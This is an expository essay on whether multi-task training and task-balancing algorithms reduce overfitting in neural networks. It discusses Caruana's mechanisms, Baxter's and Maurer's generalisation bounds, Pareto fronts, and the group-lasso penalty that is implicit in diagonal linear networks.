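# Implicit regularisation from multi-task training, and whether task-balancing algorithms provide it

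## Multi-task training, regularisation and task balancing

Multi-task training means training one neural network on several tasks at once by minimising a combination of their losses, which measure how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Engineers do this partly because one network takes less computation to run than several, and partly in the hope that the network will do better on each task than if it were trained on that task alone. When it does, a common explanation is that the extra tasks act as a regulariser, meaning that they keep the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. More recently, some researchers have offered a similar explanation for the reported success of balancing algorithms, which adjust the tasks' relative influence during training. A better test score is compatible with both explanations and with several others.

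### One network, several losses

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, built a network that performs three tasks on a photograph of a street: labelling every pixel (road, car, pedestrian), estimating the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and telling one car from the next. A large stack of layers, the encoder, turns the photograph into a set of features, and a small decoder for each task, called a head, turns those features into an output. This arrangement is called hard parameter sharing because all the tasks use the encoder's parameters. Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, traces it to work by Rich Caruana in 1993 and describes it as the most common approach to multi-task learning in neural networks. The alternative, soft parameter sharing, gives each task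 its own network and adds a penalty that pulls the networks' parameters together. That penalty is a regulariser by design, so soft sharing raises a different question from whether multi-task training regularises implicitly.

Write $\theta$ for the shared parameters, $\phi_k$ for the head of task $k$, and $L_k$ for that task's average loss over its training examples. With $K$ tasks, training looks for

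$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,L_k(\theta,\phi_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of task $k$. Each head appears in one term of the sum, so only its own task's labels train it. The shared parameters appear in every term. Their gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the total loss fastest, is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k\nabla_\theta L_k$, and this sum is where the tasks can help or hinder one another. Researchers speak of gradient conflict when two tasks' gradients point in opposing directions or differ greatly in size.

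Setting every $w_k$ to 1 gives equal weights, which some papers call unitary scalarization or uniform loss. Tasks with equal weights can still have unequal influence. In the street-scene experiments in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), the depth loss was about a tenth of the pixel-labelling loss. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres would change such a ratio without changing the problem.

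The choice of task weights can decide whether joint training helps at all. Kendall and colleagues trained a network on depth alone, as a single-task baseline, and got an error of 0.640 pixels on validation images. They then trained depth together with pixel labels under a range of weights, and the depth error fell to 0.573 at the best setting and rose to 0.664 at the worst. Doing better than the single-task baseline on unseen data is called positive transfer, and doing worse is called negative transfer. This pair of tasks showed both, depending on the two weights chosen.

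### Overfitting and its remedies

A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training data and so performs worse on test data than on training data. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of points that follow a degree-3 polynomial plus a little random noise. A degree-8 polynomial passes closer to those points than a degree-3 polynomial does, but predicts new points worse because it also fits the noise. The usual measure of overfitting is the gap between training error and test error, which *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) defines as the generalisation error. Networks can overfit on multi-task benchmarks too. Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset common in this literature, has 2,975 training photographs, few enough for a large network to fit quirks of particular streets.

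Explicit regularisation is a deliberate measure against overfitting. Weight decay penalises large parameters by replacing the loss $L(\theta)$ with $L(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dropout switches off random units of the network during training. Early stopping halts training once the score on held-out validation data stops improving.

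Implicit regularisation occurs when the training set-up favours solutions that generalise better, without a term added for that purpose. The simplest known case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, where infinitely many parameter settings fit the data exactly (interpolation). *Deep learning* (2021) describes how gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, always reaches the setting with the smallest norm. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so the parameters stay within the span of the input vectors, and the only exact fit in that span is the one with the smallest norm. The effect resembles that of very weak weight decay.

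Authors draw the line between implicit and explicit regularisation in different places. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) ties implicit regularisation to the dynamics of the optimiser. In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) complain that the literature uses both terms inconsistently. They propose a wider definition, which covers any reduction in overfitting that comes from a feature of the architecture, training data or learning algorithm not designed specifically to limit the model's capacity. Joint training could count as an implicit regulariser only under this wider definition, because a shared encoder is part of the architecture and a second set of labels is part of the data. Hernández-García and König do name it as an example. Early stopping is also disputed, and *Understanding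 deep learning requires rethinking generalization* classes it as implicit. Classifying by intent seems more useful. Early stopping is then explicit, because someone who halts training when the validation score peaks is trying to prevent overfitting. The same effect is implicit if the algorithm happens to stall early for some other reason.

### Balancing algorithms

A task-balancing algorithm adjusts the task weights, or how the task gradients are combined, during training. Some papers call it a specialized multi-task optimizer. The two families of these algorithms differ in which parameters they affect.

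Loss balancing looks at the loss values, for instance at how fast each one is falling, and rescales the losses themselves. With learning rate $\eta$ and weights $w_k$ that now change from step to step, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_k w_k\nabla_\theta L_k,\qquad \phi_k\leftarrow\phi_k-\eta\,w_k\nabla_{\phi_k}L_k .$$

Gradient balancing looks at the tasks' gradients and changes only how they combine in the shared parameters. The heads train as if no balancing were going on:

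$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_k w_k\nabla_\theta L_k,\qquad \phi_k\leftarrow\phi_k-\eta\,\nabla_{\phi_k}L_k .$$

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, identify the factor $w_k$ in the head's update as the major difference between the families. Suppose an algorithm halves the weight on depth. Under loss balancing the depth head now learns at half speed, and may have fitted less of its training data when training ends. Under gradient balancing the head carries on at full speed, so any direct effect on overfitting has to come through the encoder. (Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, largely cancel a constant factor on a head, so in practice the contrast is weaker than the formulas suggest.)

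Gradient balancing also takes more compute than loss balancing, which takes about as much as equal weights. *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (2026) reports that the time and memory gradient balancing needs per step typically grow with the number of tasks multiplied by the number of parameters, and proposes a way to remove the dependence on the number of tasks. Kurin and colleagues measured one gradient-balancing algorithm at roughly 35 times the training time of equal weights on a face-image dataset with 40 tasks. Researchers still pursue gradient balancing because, according to *Feed m Birds with One Scone*, it performs better than loss balancing.

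### Fixed weights and the Pareto front

The natural alternative to a balancing algorithm is a set of fixed weights, chosen before training. With two tasks, the effect of fixed weights can be pictured on a plot where each network that one could train is a point, with its pixel-labelling loss on the horizontal axis and its depth loss on the vertical axis. One network dominates another if it is no worse on either loss and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, which runs along the lower-left edge of the points. A network on the front can reduce its depth loss only by increasing its pixel-labelling loss.

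All points with the same weighted sum of losses lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its tilt. Minimising the sum means sliding the line towards the origin until it just touches the cloud, at a point on the front. Putting more weight on depth tilts the line so that it touches the front where the depth loss is lower. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) points out that when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some choice of weights reaches any given point on the front. In that case, no algorithm can beat training to convergence with well-chosen fixed weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so the front can bulge away from the origin. The line then touches the ends of the bulge and misses the points between them. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey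 by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes this limitation.

Whether the Pareto fronts of real networks have non-convex regions that fixed weights cannot reach is an empirical question, and the evidence so far somewhat favours fixed weights. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) starts from recent studies in which well-chosen fixed weights match or beat balancing algorithms. Good weights are hard to find by grid search when there are many tasks. Testing ten candidate ratios for two tasks takes ten training runs, while the same grid over ten tasks would take a billion.

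The picture also shows that a balancing algorithm can appear better just by landing on a different point of the same front. That point may score higher on a benchmark that averages the two task scores, but may not on one that weights the tasks differently. A real improvement moves the front towards the origin. Training losses and test losses have separate fronts. The guarantees about fixed weights apply to the training losses, and overfitting can make the test front look quite different. If the network is large enough to interpolate every task, the training front shrinks to a single point near the origin, and the training losses no longer trade off against each other.

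Some balancing algorithms aim at a weaker target than the front. A Pareto-stationary point is one from which no small step lowers every task's loss at once. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, state the condition as

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\nabla_\theta L_k=0\quad\text{for some }\alpha_k\ge 0\text{ with }\sum_k\alpha_k=1,$$

together with a zero gradient for each head. Every point on the front satisfies it, but so do others. If the depth gradient and the pixel-labelling gradient point in exactly opposite directions, the condition on the shared parameters holds even when both losses are still high. An algorithm content with any such point may stop well short of fitting the training data.

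### Two claims

The joint-training claim, that training on several tasks reduces overfitting compared with the single-task baseline, is old and widespread. Ruder writes that hard parameter sharing "greatly reduces the risk of overfitting", and Crawshaw (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, lists reduced overfitting among the advantages of multi-task learning as a whole.

The balancing claim is that balancing algorithms reduce overfitting more than equal weights do on the same tasks. Kurin and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for the algorithms' reported gains. If they are right, the gains are rather less impressive, because weight decay and early stopping also reduce overfitting, with much less computation.

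Evidence that multi-task training regularises a network is not evidence that task-balancing algorithms do, or vice versa. Joint training could have a strong regularising effect that balancing algorithms do not add to, and a balancing algorithm could reduce overfitting even in a network whose tasks do not help each other.

### Three explanations of a better test score

Researchers often use "regularise" loosely enough to cover several mechanisms. Kendall and colleagues write in a caption that cues from depth are used to "regularize and improve the generalization" of pixel labelling. But Crawshaw notes that a sudden jump in depth is a good hint that one object ends and another begins. A network that learns to detect such jumps has therefore gained information about where the labels change, as well as any restraint on fitting noise. A third possibility is that the network reached a lower training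 loss. The three explanations lead to different expectations relative to the baseline, which is the single-task network for the joint-training claim and equal weights for the balancing claim.

| Explanation of the better test score | Training loss, against the baseline | Gap between training and test scores | After adding ordinary regularisation to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less overfitting | Equal or higher | Narrower | The baseline catches up |
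| Information from other tasks | Could go either way | Usually narrower | Much of the advantage remains |
| Better optimisation | Lower | Similar or wider | The baseline gains little, or gets worse |

The best way to check whether a balancing algorithm improves optimisation is to look at training loss. If equal weights already bring every task's training loss close to its minimum, the algorithm can reduce it little further. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights did this on the face-image dataset with all explicit regularisation removed. One can also compare networks at the same training loss, as Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) do in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* Any difference in test accuracy between those networks cannot come from one having reached a lower training loss.

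The gap between training and test performance is limited evidence of regularisation. Less overfitting narrows it, but information from other tasks usually does too, since useful labels from a second task also steer the network away from accidental patterns. The gap also narrows when a network gets worse on its training data without improving on the test data. A narrower gap is therefore a benefit only if the test score also improves.

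Only the last column can separate less overfitting from information. Weight decay can keep parameters small, but it cannot provide information about where the depth edges are. So an advantage over a well-regularised baseline suggests that information is responsible, at least for the joint-training claim. The inference is weaker for the balancing claim because both networks see the same labels, so the explanation must also assume that the algorithm helps the shared parameters make better use of them. Better optimisation could also explain an advantage there. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) tuned weight decay for both equal weights and balancing algorithms. Most of the algorithms still outperformed equal weights on a hard version of Cityscapes with three tasks and 19 pixel classes, which less overfitting alone does not easily explain.

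If the baseline does catch up, that doesn't by itself show that the balancing algorithm works by regularising, because two methods can reach the same score for different reasons. The case for regularisation is stronger if the balancing algorithm gains less than the baseline from the same amount of weight decay, as one would expect if it already supplied some of the effect. Tuning can also confound the comparison. Anyone who adds regularisation to a baseline has to search for the right amount, and usually searches over learning rates at the same time. Xin and colleagues argue that under-tuned baselines account for many of the gains in this literature. If they are right, a baseline may catch up because the search found a better learning rate, not because of the added regularisation.

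## How a shared representation limits overfitting

The oldest argument for joint training as a regulariser is that it restricts what the shared encoder can learn. If a depth sensor misreads one parked van, a network trained on depth alone can lower its training loss by developing a feature that responds to little besides that van. If the same encoder also has to support pixel labelling, that feature uses capacity the second task could use, without helping with that task. Training should therefore favour features that serve both tasks over features that fit the noise in one. Ruder argues that the more tasks a network learns at once, the more its representation has to capture all of them, and the less likely it is to overfit any one.

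This argument assumes that encoder capacity is scarce and that some features are useful for both tasks. It doesn't establish whether the second task helps by restricting the encoder or by providing evidence about which features are real.

### Caruana's mechanisms

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) describes four ways an extra task can improve a network's test performance. All four arise because the tasks' gradients add up at the shared layer. Ruder's summary keeps the list but renames some items.

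The simplest mechanism is noise averaging. When two tasks depend on the same feature $F$ of the input and their labels contain independent errors, a network that learns both can estimate $F$ from two noisy signals instead of one. In the extreme case, where the tasks are identical and only the errors differ, averaging the two labels halves the variance of the noise. Overfitting falls because the network has more evidence about $F$, so this is information transfer. Averaging doesn't help if the errors coincide, as they might if one careless annotator produced both sets of labels.

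In an earlier paper, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana gives a version that needs no noise. Let one task be "$A$ or $F$" and the other "not-$A$ or $F$". Whenever $A$ is true, the first label is true whatever $F$ is, so it reveals $F$ only when $A$ is false. The second label reveals $F$ only when $A$ is true. If $A$ is true half the time, 1,000 training examples give a single-task network information about $F$ 500 times and a joint network 1,000 times, and no penalty on the parameters could supply the information the single-task network lacks.

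Attention focusing, which Caruana calls attribute selection, follows from this. When a network has many inputs and few training examples, it is hard to identify which inputs matter to $F$, and better evidence about $F$ makes this easier. The outcome looks like regularisation because the network stops relying on irrelevant inputs. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each parameter and drives many of them to zero, is used for much the same purpose. But the penalty uses only one task's labels, whereas multi-task training reduces overfitting by adding information from the other tasks' labels.

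Eavesdropping occurs when a feature is easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. In Caruana's simulated driving problem, single-task networks that learned to steer often ignored lane markings, which take up little of the image and change in appearance. A network also trained to locate the markings develops features for them, which the steering output can then use. The benefit comes mainly from information transfer but also from better optimisation, since gradient descent might fail to find the feature even if the steering labels contain enough evidence for it. In an earlier paper, Caruana noted that the test error of the eavesdropping task sometimes rises as the task starts to overfit, then falls again once the network connects it to something useful learned for another task, so stopping training at the first rise would miss the benefit.

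Representation bias, in which an extra task affects which of several possible solutions the network reaches, comes closest to implicit regularisation. Caruana constructed two tasks with two good solutions each, $A$ or $B$ for the first and $A$ or $C$ for the second. Separate training found each task's two solutions equally often. Joint training usually found $A$ for both, even though the network was large enough to hold separate solutions. When he changed the first task so that training always found $B$ for it, training usually found $C$ for the second, because the first task's gradients pulled the shared layer away from $A$.

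Caruana's experiments showed that training tends towards the common solution, but he acknowledged that they did not show that this solution generalises better. He conjectured that it often does. He also pointed out that representation bias, unlike the other mechanisms, operates even with unlimited data. Overfitting is impossible in that case, so the bias can only affect optimisation.

Ruder lists regularisation as a fifth way that multi-task training helps, arguing that joint training lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Listing it separately makes sense, because restricting what the encoder can fit might help even if the other task carried no useful information. Caruana reports that adding an output trained on pure noise sometimes does improve the others. In his control experiments, however, the gains depended on the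 extra labels being related to the main task.

### Dividing the cost of the encoder

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out how many examples are enough to keep test error close to training error when tasks share an encoder. Take $K$ tasks with $m$ training examples each. The encoder has $W$ parameters and turns an input into $r$ features. Each head takes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant and squashes the result into a fixed range, so it has $r+1$ parameters. For fixed bounds on the size of the parameters, it is enough that

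$$m\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\left(r+1+\frac{W}{K}\right)\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap between test error and training error, both averaged over the tasks. The chance that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $W$, $r$, $K$, $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. The guarantee covers every setting of the parameters, so it holds however the parameters were trained.

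The important part is $r+1+W/K$. The whole network has $W+K(r+1)$ parameters, and this is each task's share of them. The tasks split the cost of the encoder, while each pays for its own head in full. With an encoder of 10,000 parameters and 20 features, the shares are:

| Tasks ($K$) | Share of the encoder ($W/K$) | Own head ($r+1$) | Parameters per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 21 | 10,021 |
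| 10 | 1,000 | 21 | 1,021 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21 | 31 |

The number of examples each task needs is roughly proportional to the last column. Training on ten tasks together reduces it by about 90 per cent. Adding tasks beyond 1,000 reduces it very little, because each task still needs enough examples to fit the 21 parameters of its own head. The total number of examples across all tasks still rises as tasks are added.

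Ruder cites related work by Baxter for the claim that the risk of overfitting the shared parameters is "an order N" smaller than that of overfitting the heads, where N is the number of tasks. The bound above supports a weaker claim because it divides the encoder's contribution by the number of tasks, but the encoder is usually far larger than a head before that division. With 100 tasks in the table, the encoder still accounts for 100 of the 121 parameters.

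The bound limits the gap between training and test error for any collection of tasks, even unrelated ones. Unrelated tasks raise the training error, because no single set of 20 features fits them all, so test error can rise even as the gap narrows.

In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) used more recent techniques to derive a bound that likewise has one term for the encoder and one for the heads. It limits how far the network's test error can exceed the lowest error that any encoder and heads of the chosen kind could reach. For typical encoders, the encoder's term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mK}$ and the heads' term like $1/\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the encoder's term without changing the heads' term.

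They also found that sharing helps little when the representation has nearly as many features as the input has dimensions. For $r$ linear features and inputs spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the joint bound to the standard single-task bound approaches $\sqrt{r/d}$ as the number of tasks grows. With 50 input dimensions, this ratio is 0.2 for 2 features and 0.89 for 40, because an encoder with 40 features discards so little that the heads have nearly as much to learn as before.

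### How much capacity to share

A wide encoder can remove the constraint. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) shows this for a linear network trained on squared error. The encoder is a matrix $B$ with $r$ columns, the head of task $i$ is a vector $a_i$, and the network's prediction for an input $x$ is $x^\top B a_i$. Let $\beta_i$ be the parameter vector that task $i$ would learn alone. If $r$ is at least the number of tasks $K$, the $i$-th column of $B$ can be $\beta_i$, and $a_i$ can select that column. Every task then reaches its lowest possible training loss with exactly its single-task solution, including any noise that solution had fitted.

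Baxter's way of counting parameters gives the same threshold. A linear encoder from $d$ inputs to $r$ features has $dr$ parameters, so with $K$ tasks each task's share is $dr/K$. At $r=K$ the share is $d$, which is what a task would need without sharing. With 50 inputs and 5 features, each task's share is 50 parameters if there are five tasks and 5 if there are fifty.

Wu and colleagues' result is about which solutions exist. If each task has enough data to determine $\beta_i$ uniquely, joint training to the minimum must give that same $\beta_i$. With fewer examples than input dimensions, many other solutions fit just as well, and gradient descent may reach one in which the tasks affect each other.

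An encoder that is too narrow causes interference. With $r=1$, every task has to use a multiple of the same vector, which suits only tasks whose solutions point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that joint training can hurt even when solutions are similar. They simulated pairs of tasks whose solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Joint training helped the target task when the inputs of both tasks varied mostly along the same directions. When the other task's inputs varied mostly along different directions, joint training hurt the target until the other task had many examples, because the other task's labels were informative mainly about parts of the shared vector that mattered little to the target. Related tasks therefore need both similar solutions and data that bear on the same parts of those solutions. Caruana considered the lack of a good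 definition of relatedness perhaps the hardest obstacle to a better theory.

Maurer and colleagues tested encoders that were too wide or too narrow on simulated classification tasks with 50 input dimensions. Using 5 features when 2 were enough slightly reduced the advantage over separate training. Using 2 when the tasks needed 5 hurt performance severely, although joint training still beat separate training over the same range of task and sample numbers. They used up to 150 tasks, so even the 5-feature encoder was usually far narrower than the width at which sharing stops limiting overfitting.

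Caruana's experience seems to suggest the opposite. He wrote in an earlier paper that restricting capacity to force sharing usually hurts, and that the mechanisms of multi-task learning do not depend on this restriction. In *Multitask Learning*, he reported that the best results usually required a wider shared layer as the number of tasks grew. In one medical problem, the main task was to rank pneumonia patients by risk, and the joint network also predicted 35 laboratory results. About 32 hidden units were near the best for the single-task network, while preliminary experiments suggested that the joint network would do somewhat better with as many as 512.

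Wu and colleagues and Caruana disagree less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues recommend a shared module smaller than the single-task modules combined, and 512 units may well meet this condition for 36 tasks. Caruana warns against a shared module *much* smaller than that combined size. In his networks, all the heads also began by using the same random features, and the tasks came to use different features only if training led them to. Sharing can therefore persist in a network that has room for separate solutions, so encoder width alone does not determine how strongly the tasks constrain each other.

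Caruana expected weight decay to promote sharing, because it reduces the effective number of free parameters. If he was right, explicit regularisation and joint training are not simply substitutes, and a joint network could gain more from weight decay than a single-task network does.

### Large heads

Large heads can also weaken the constraint. Baxter's heads are tiny, but many networks put several layers on top of the encoder for each task, and sharing the encoder does not reduce the number of parameters per task in those layers. If each head in the table had 5,000 parameters instead of 21, going from one task to 100 would lower the parameters per task from 15,000 to 5,100, a factor of three instead of eighty.

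Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Can Small Heads Help?*, varied the size of these task-specific towers. They trained networks on two synthetic regression tasks built from sine waves, with a few frequencies in common. The Pareto front on test data improved as the towers grew from 0 to 5 hidden layers, then deteriorated rapidly from 5 to 9. Wang and colleagues attribute the deterioration to a loss of sharing, because a large tower can learn by itself what the encoder would otherwise have to learn for both tasks. But they saw similar trends when they enlarged the shared layers instead, and ordinary overfitting by an oversized network would also produce such trends.

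Their proposed remedy is better evidence for the explanation. During training they gave each task a second, much smaller head with the same labels, and discarded it afterwards. With $\theta$ for the encoder, $\phi_k$ for the main head of task $k$ and $\phi_k^{a}$ for the small one, the loss becomes

$$\sum_k w_k\left[L_k(\theta,\phi_k)+\gamma\,L_k(\theta,\phi_k^{a})\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the influence of the small heads. A small head can do little processing of its own, so its loss falls only if the encoder already provides useful features. On a task pair that asks for each of two overlapping handwritten digits, small extra heads gave a better Pareto front than extra heads as large as the originals. In a single-task digit network, they helped a small model but made no significant difference to medium and large ones.

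The small heads add no labels, so the gain cannot come from new information. It may come from better use of the existing labels, since when the shared encoder does more of the processing, each task can use more of what the encoder learned from the other. Wang and colleagues call the effect implicit regularisation, but it is explicit by the definition used here because they added the extra loss to improve generalisation.

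### What the bounds leave open

Proving that joint training overfits less than separate training requires an upper bound on the error of joint training that lies below a lower bound on the error of separate training. Comparing two upper bounds is not enough, because the single-task network may do far better than its own bound. Maurer and colleagues provide such a proof in a special case, where the tasks are noiseless two-way classifications in $d$ dimensions that all depend on the same small number $r$ of features. A learner that treats all directions in the input space alike, and has a tenth as many examples as dimensions, must misclassify about 30 per cent of new points when $d$ is large. With enough tasks, and with far more than $r$ but far fewer than $d$ examples per task, the upper bound on the error of a head trained on the shared features falls below the lower bound for such a learner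 with the same number of examples.

Weight decay treats all directions alike, so the lower limit applies to a linear classifier trained with any amount of it. In this setting, a well-regularised single-task baseline cannot match multi-task training, because the other tasks' labels show which few directions matter and its own labels do not. The statistical argument for sharing therefore rests at least as much on the information the other tasks add as on regularisation.

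These guarantees greatly overstate how many tasks are needed. Maurer and colleagues had to consider up to 100 billion tasks to map where theory favours sharing, but their simulations showed a benefit with at most 150. They attribute the difference partly to loose estimates. Baxter's theory also requires a number of tasks proportional to $W$ before the features are guaranteed to suit new tasks, but he reports an experiment in which features with several hundred thousand parameters, trained on 400 Japanese characters, worked well on about 2,600 others.

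The formula is not a useful prediction of how many examples a modern encoder needs. With 10 million shared parameters, three tasks, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a generous $C=1$, it gives more than 750 million examples per task, whereas Cityscapes has fewer than 3,000. Baxter did prove a nearly matching lower bound for networks of hard threshold units, so the form $r+W/K$ is not just an artefact of the proof. But the lower bound shows only that some set of tasks is that hard, and street-scene tasks need not be.

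The assumptions also fit multi-task benchmarks poorly. As Caruana points out, Baxter's theory assumes that each task has its own independently drawn examples, while in practice the extra labels usually belong to the same examples. Three labels on one photograph probably provide less information for learning a good encoder than one label on each of three photographs, so dividing $W$ by the full number of tasks is too optimistic for Cityscapes.

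Finally, the bounds don't take into account how training proceeds. Caruana found that joint training often hurt performance when he got early stopping wrong, because tasks overfit at different times and one that has begun to overfit can make the others overfit too through the shared layer. A bound that covers every parameter setting equally cannot account for this, or for any tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others that fit just as well.

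## The implicit penalty in joint training

For a few simple networks, researchers have derived a penalty that describes which solutions joint training favours among those that fit equally well. The penalty links the tasks, because using a feature for one task adds less to the penalty when other tasks already use it. This link follows from sharing an encoder and does not have to be added to the loss. However, most of the proofs assume weight decay or something close to it, so usually only part of the penalty is implicit.

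### A discount on shared features

*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) studies joint training in diagonal linear networks, the simplest case. Such a network multiplies each input $x_j$ by a shared weight $u_j$ and then by a separate weight $v_{kj}$ for each task $k$. Task $k$'s prediction is therefore $\sum_j\beta_{kj}x_j$, with $\beta_{kj}=u_jv_{kj}$. The network can compute only what ordinary linear regression can, but its coefficients are products of parameters, and this changes which solutions have a small parameter norm.

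Lippl and Lindsey looked for the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters among all those that fit every task's training data exactly. Very weak weight decay would select this solution. Doubling $u_j$ and halving every $v_{kj}$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so one can choose $u_j$ freely for any given coefficients. The parameters attached to input $j$ then cost

$$u_j^2+\sum_k v_{kj}^2\;=\;u_j^2+\frac{1}{u_j^2}\sum_k\beta_{kj}^2 .$$

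This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $u_j^2=\sqrt{\sum_k\beta_{kj}^2}$. Adding up the inputs gives a total cost of

$$2\sum_j\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k\beta_{kj}^2}\,.$$

Without the factor of 2, this is the $\ell_{1,2}$ norm. Dropping the factor doesn't change which solution has the smallest penalty. Statisticians call a penalty of this form the group lasso. With a single task, it reduces to the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

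Suppose two tasks each need one input, with a coefficient of 1. If they use the same input, the norm is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$. If they use different inputs, it is $1+1=2$. For two separate networks, the norms sum to 2 in either case, because neither network's norm depends on which input the other uses. Joint training therefore lowers the penalty when the tasks share an input and leaves it unchanged when they don't.

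The size of the discount depends on how heavily the other task uses the input. If the other task's coefficient is $a$, a coefficient of $b$ adds $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a$ to the norm:

| Other task's coefficient ($a$) | Added cost of $b=1$ | Added cost of $b=2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

Doubling the coefficient on an input doubles its penalty if the other task does not use that input, as under an $\ell_1$ penalty, which favours using few inputs. If the other task uses the input heavily, the penalty quadruples, as under a squared ($\ell_2$) penalty, which favours small coefficients on many inputs. Lippl and Lindsey prove an exact trade-off between how much an input's penalty depends on the other task and how strongly it favours using few inputs.

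The discount can change which solution the network learns. Suppose a task with a small training set can be fitted using either input $A$ with a coefficient of 1 or input $B$ with a coefficient of 0.8, where $B$ matches the labels only by chance. A single-task network would learn to use $B$ because it gives the smaller norm. If a second task already uses $A$ with a coefficient of 1, then using $A$ for the first task adds only 0.41 to the joint norm, while using $B$ still adds 0.8, so the joint network learns to use $A$. This is Caruana's representation bias, quantified by the penalty. It helps here because the second task's labels favour the right input. If the second task had used $B$, the discount would have reinforced the mistake. So although the penalty has the form of a regulariser, much of its benefit comes from information in the other task's labels.

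Lippl and Lindsey tested the penalty on simulated tasks that each used 40 of 1,000 inputs. The auxiliary task had 1,024 training examples, and they varied the number for the main task. Joint training beat single-task training when the two tasks shared all 40 inputs, and also when they shared only 20 or 30. With few main-task examples, the joint networks reached solutions with a lower $\ell_{1,2}$ norm than the true coefficients, as one would expect if training were minimising that norm. The single-task networks did not do this consistently.

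The weaker preference for few inputs also meant that when the main task used only a small subset of the auxiliary task's inputs, joint training benefited little from the subset being small. The implicit penalty was lower for all 40 of the auxiliary task's inputs, including those the main task did not need.

### Gradient descent without weight decay

The derivation assumes that training finds the smallest parameters, but for several tasks it is not fully known whether gradient descent does so without weight decay. For one task with squared error, earlier work showed that a two-layer diagonal network reaches the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm when its initial weights are very small, and the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm when they are large. Researchers are still extending the single-task theory. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves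 that a modified $\ell_1$ norm describes the outcome for deeper networks when the initial weights are vanishingly small. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, carry the analysis over from idealised continuous training to the finite steps used in practice.

With several outputs the proof is much harder, and Lippl and Lindsey call the $\ell_{1,2}$ norm a reasonable heuristic for gradient descent on squared error. One can see why it is reasonable from the equations of training. Write $g_{kj}$ for the derivative of the total loss with respect to $\beta_{kj}$. With very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

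$$\dot u_j=-\sum_k v_{kj}\,g_{kj},\qquad \dot v_{kj}=-u_j\,g_{kj}.$$

The second equation shows how one task helps another. If the depth task has already enlarged $u_j$, the pixel-labelling task's weight on the same input grows faster than its weight on an input no task uses. Multiplying the first equation by $u_j$ and the second by $v_{kj}$ also shows that $u_j^2-\sum_k v_{kj}^2$ stays constant during training. If all weights start near zero, $u_j^2$ therefore stays close to $\sum_k v_{kj}^2$. For given coefficients, the penalty is smallest when these two quantities are equal, so gradient descent automatically divides the coefficients between encoder and heads in nearly the best way. A proof that it also reaches the coefficients with the smallest penalty is still missing.

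*Implicit Regularization for Group Sparsity* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies a single regression task whose inputs fall into groups. Each group has one shared magnitude $u_g$ and a vector $v_g$, so its coefficients are $u_g^2v_g$. A joint diagonal network has nearly the same form, with $u$ in place of $u^2$, if we put all the tasks' coefficients in one long vector and treat the coefficients on each input as a group. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent favours solutions that use few groups, even with no penalty in the loss. Their first proof requires uncorrelated inputs, a small initialisation in a suitable direction and a stopping time within a certain window. A variant that trains magnitudes and directions separately works under weaker conditions on the inputs.

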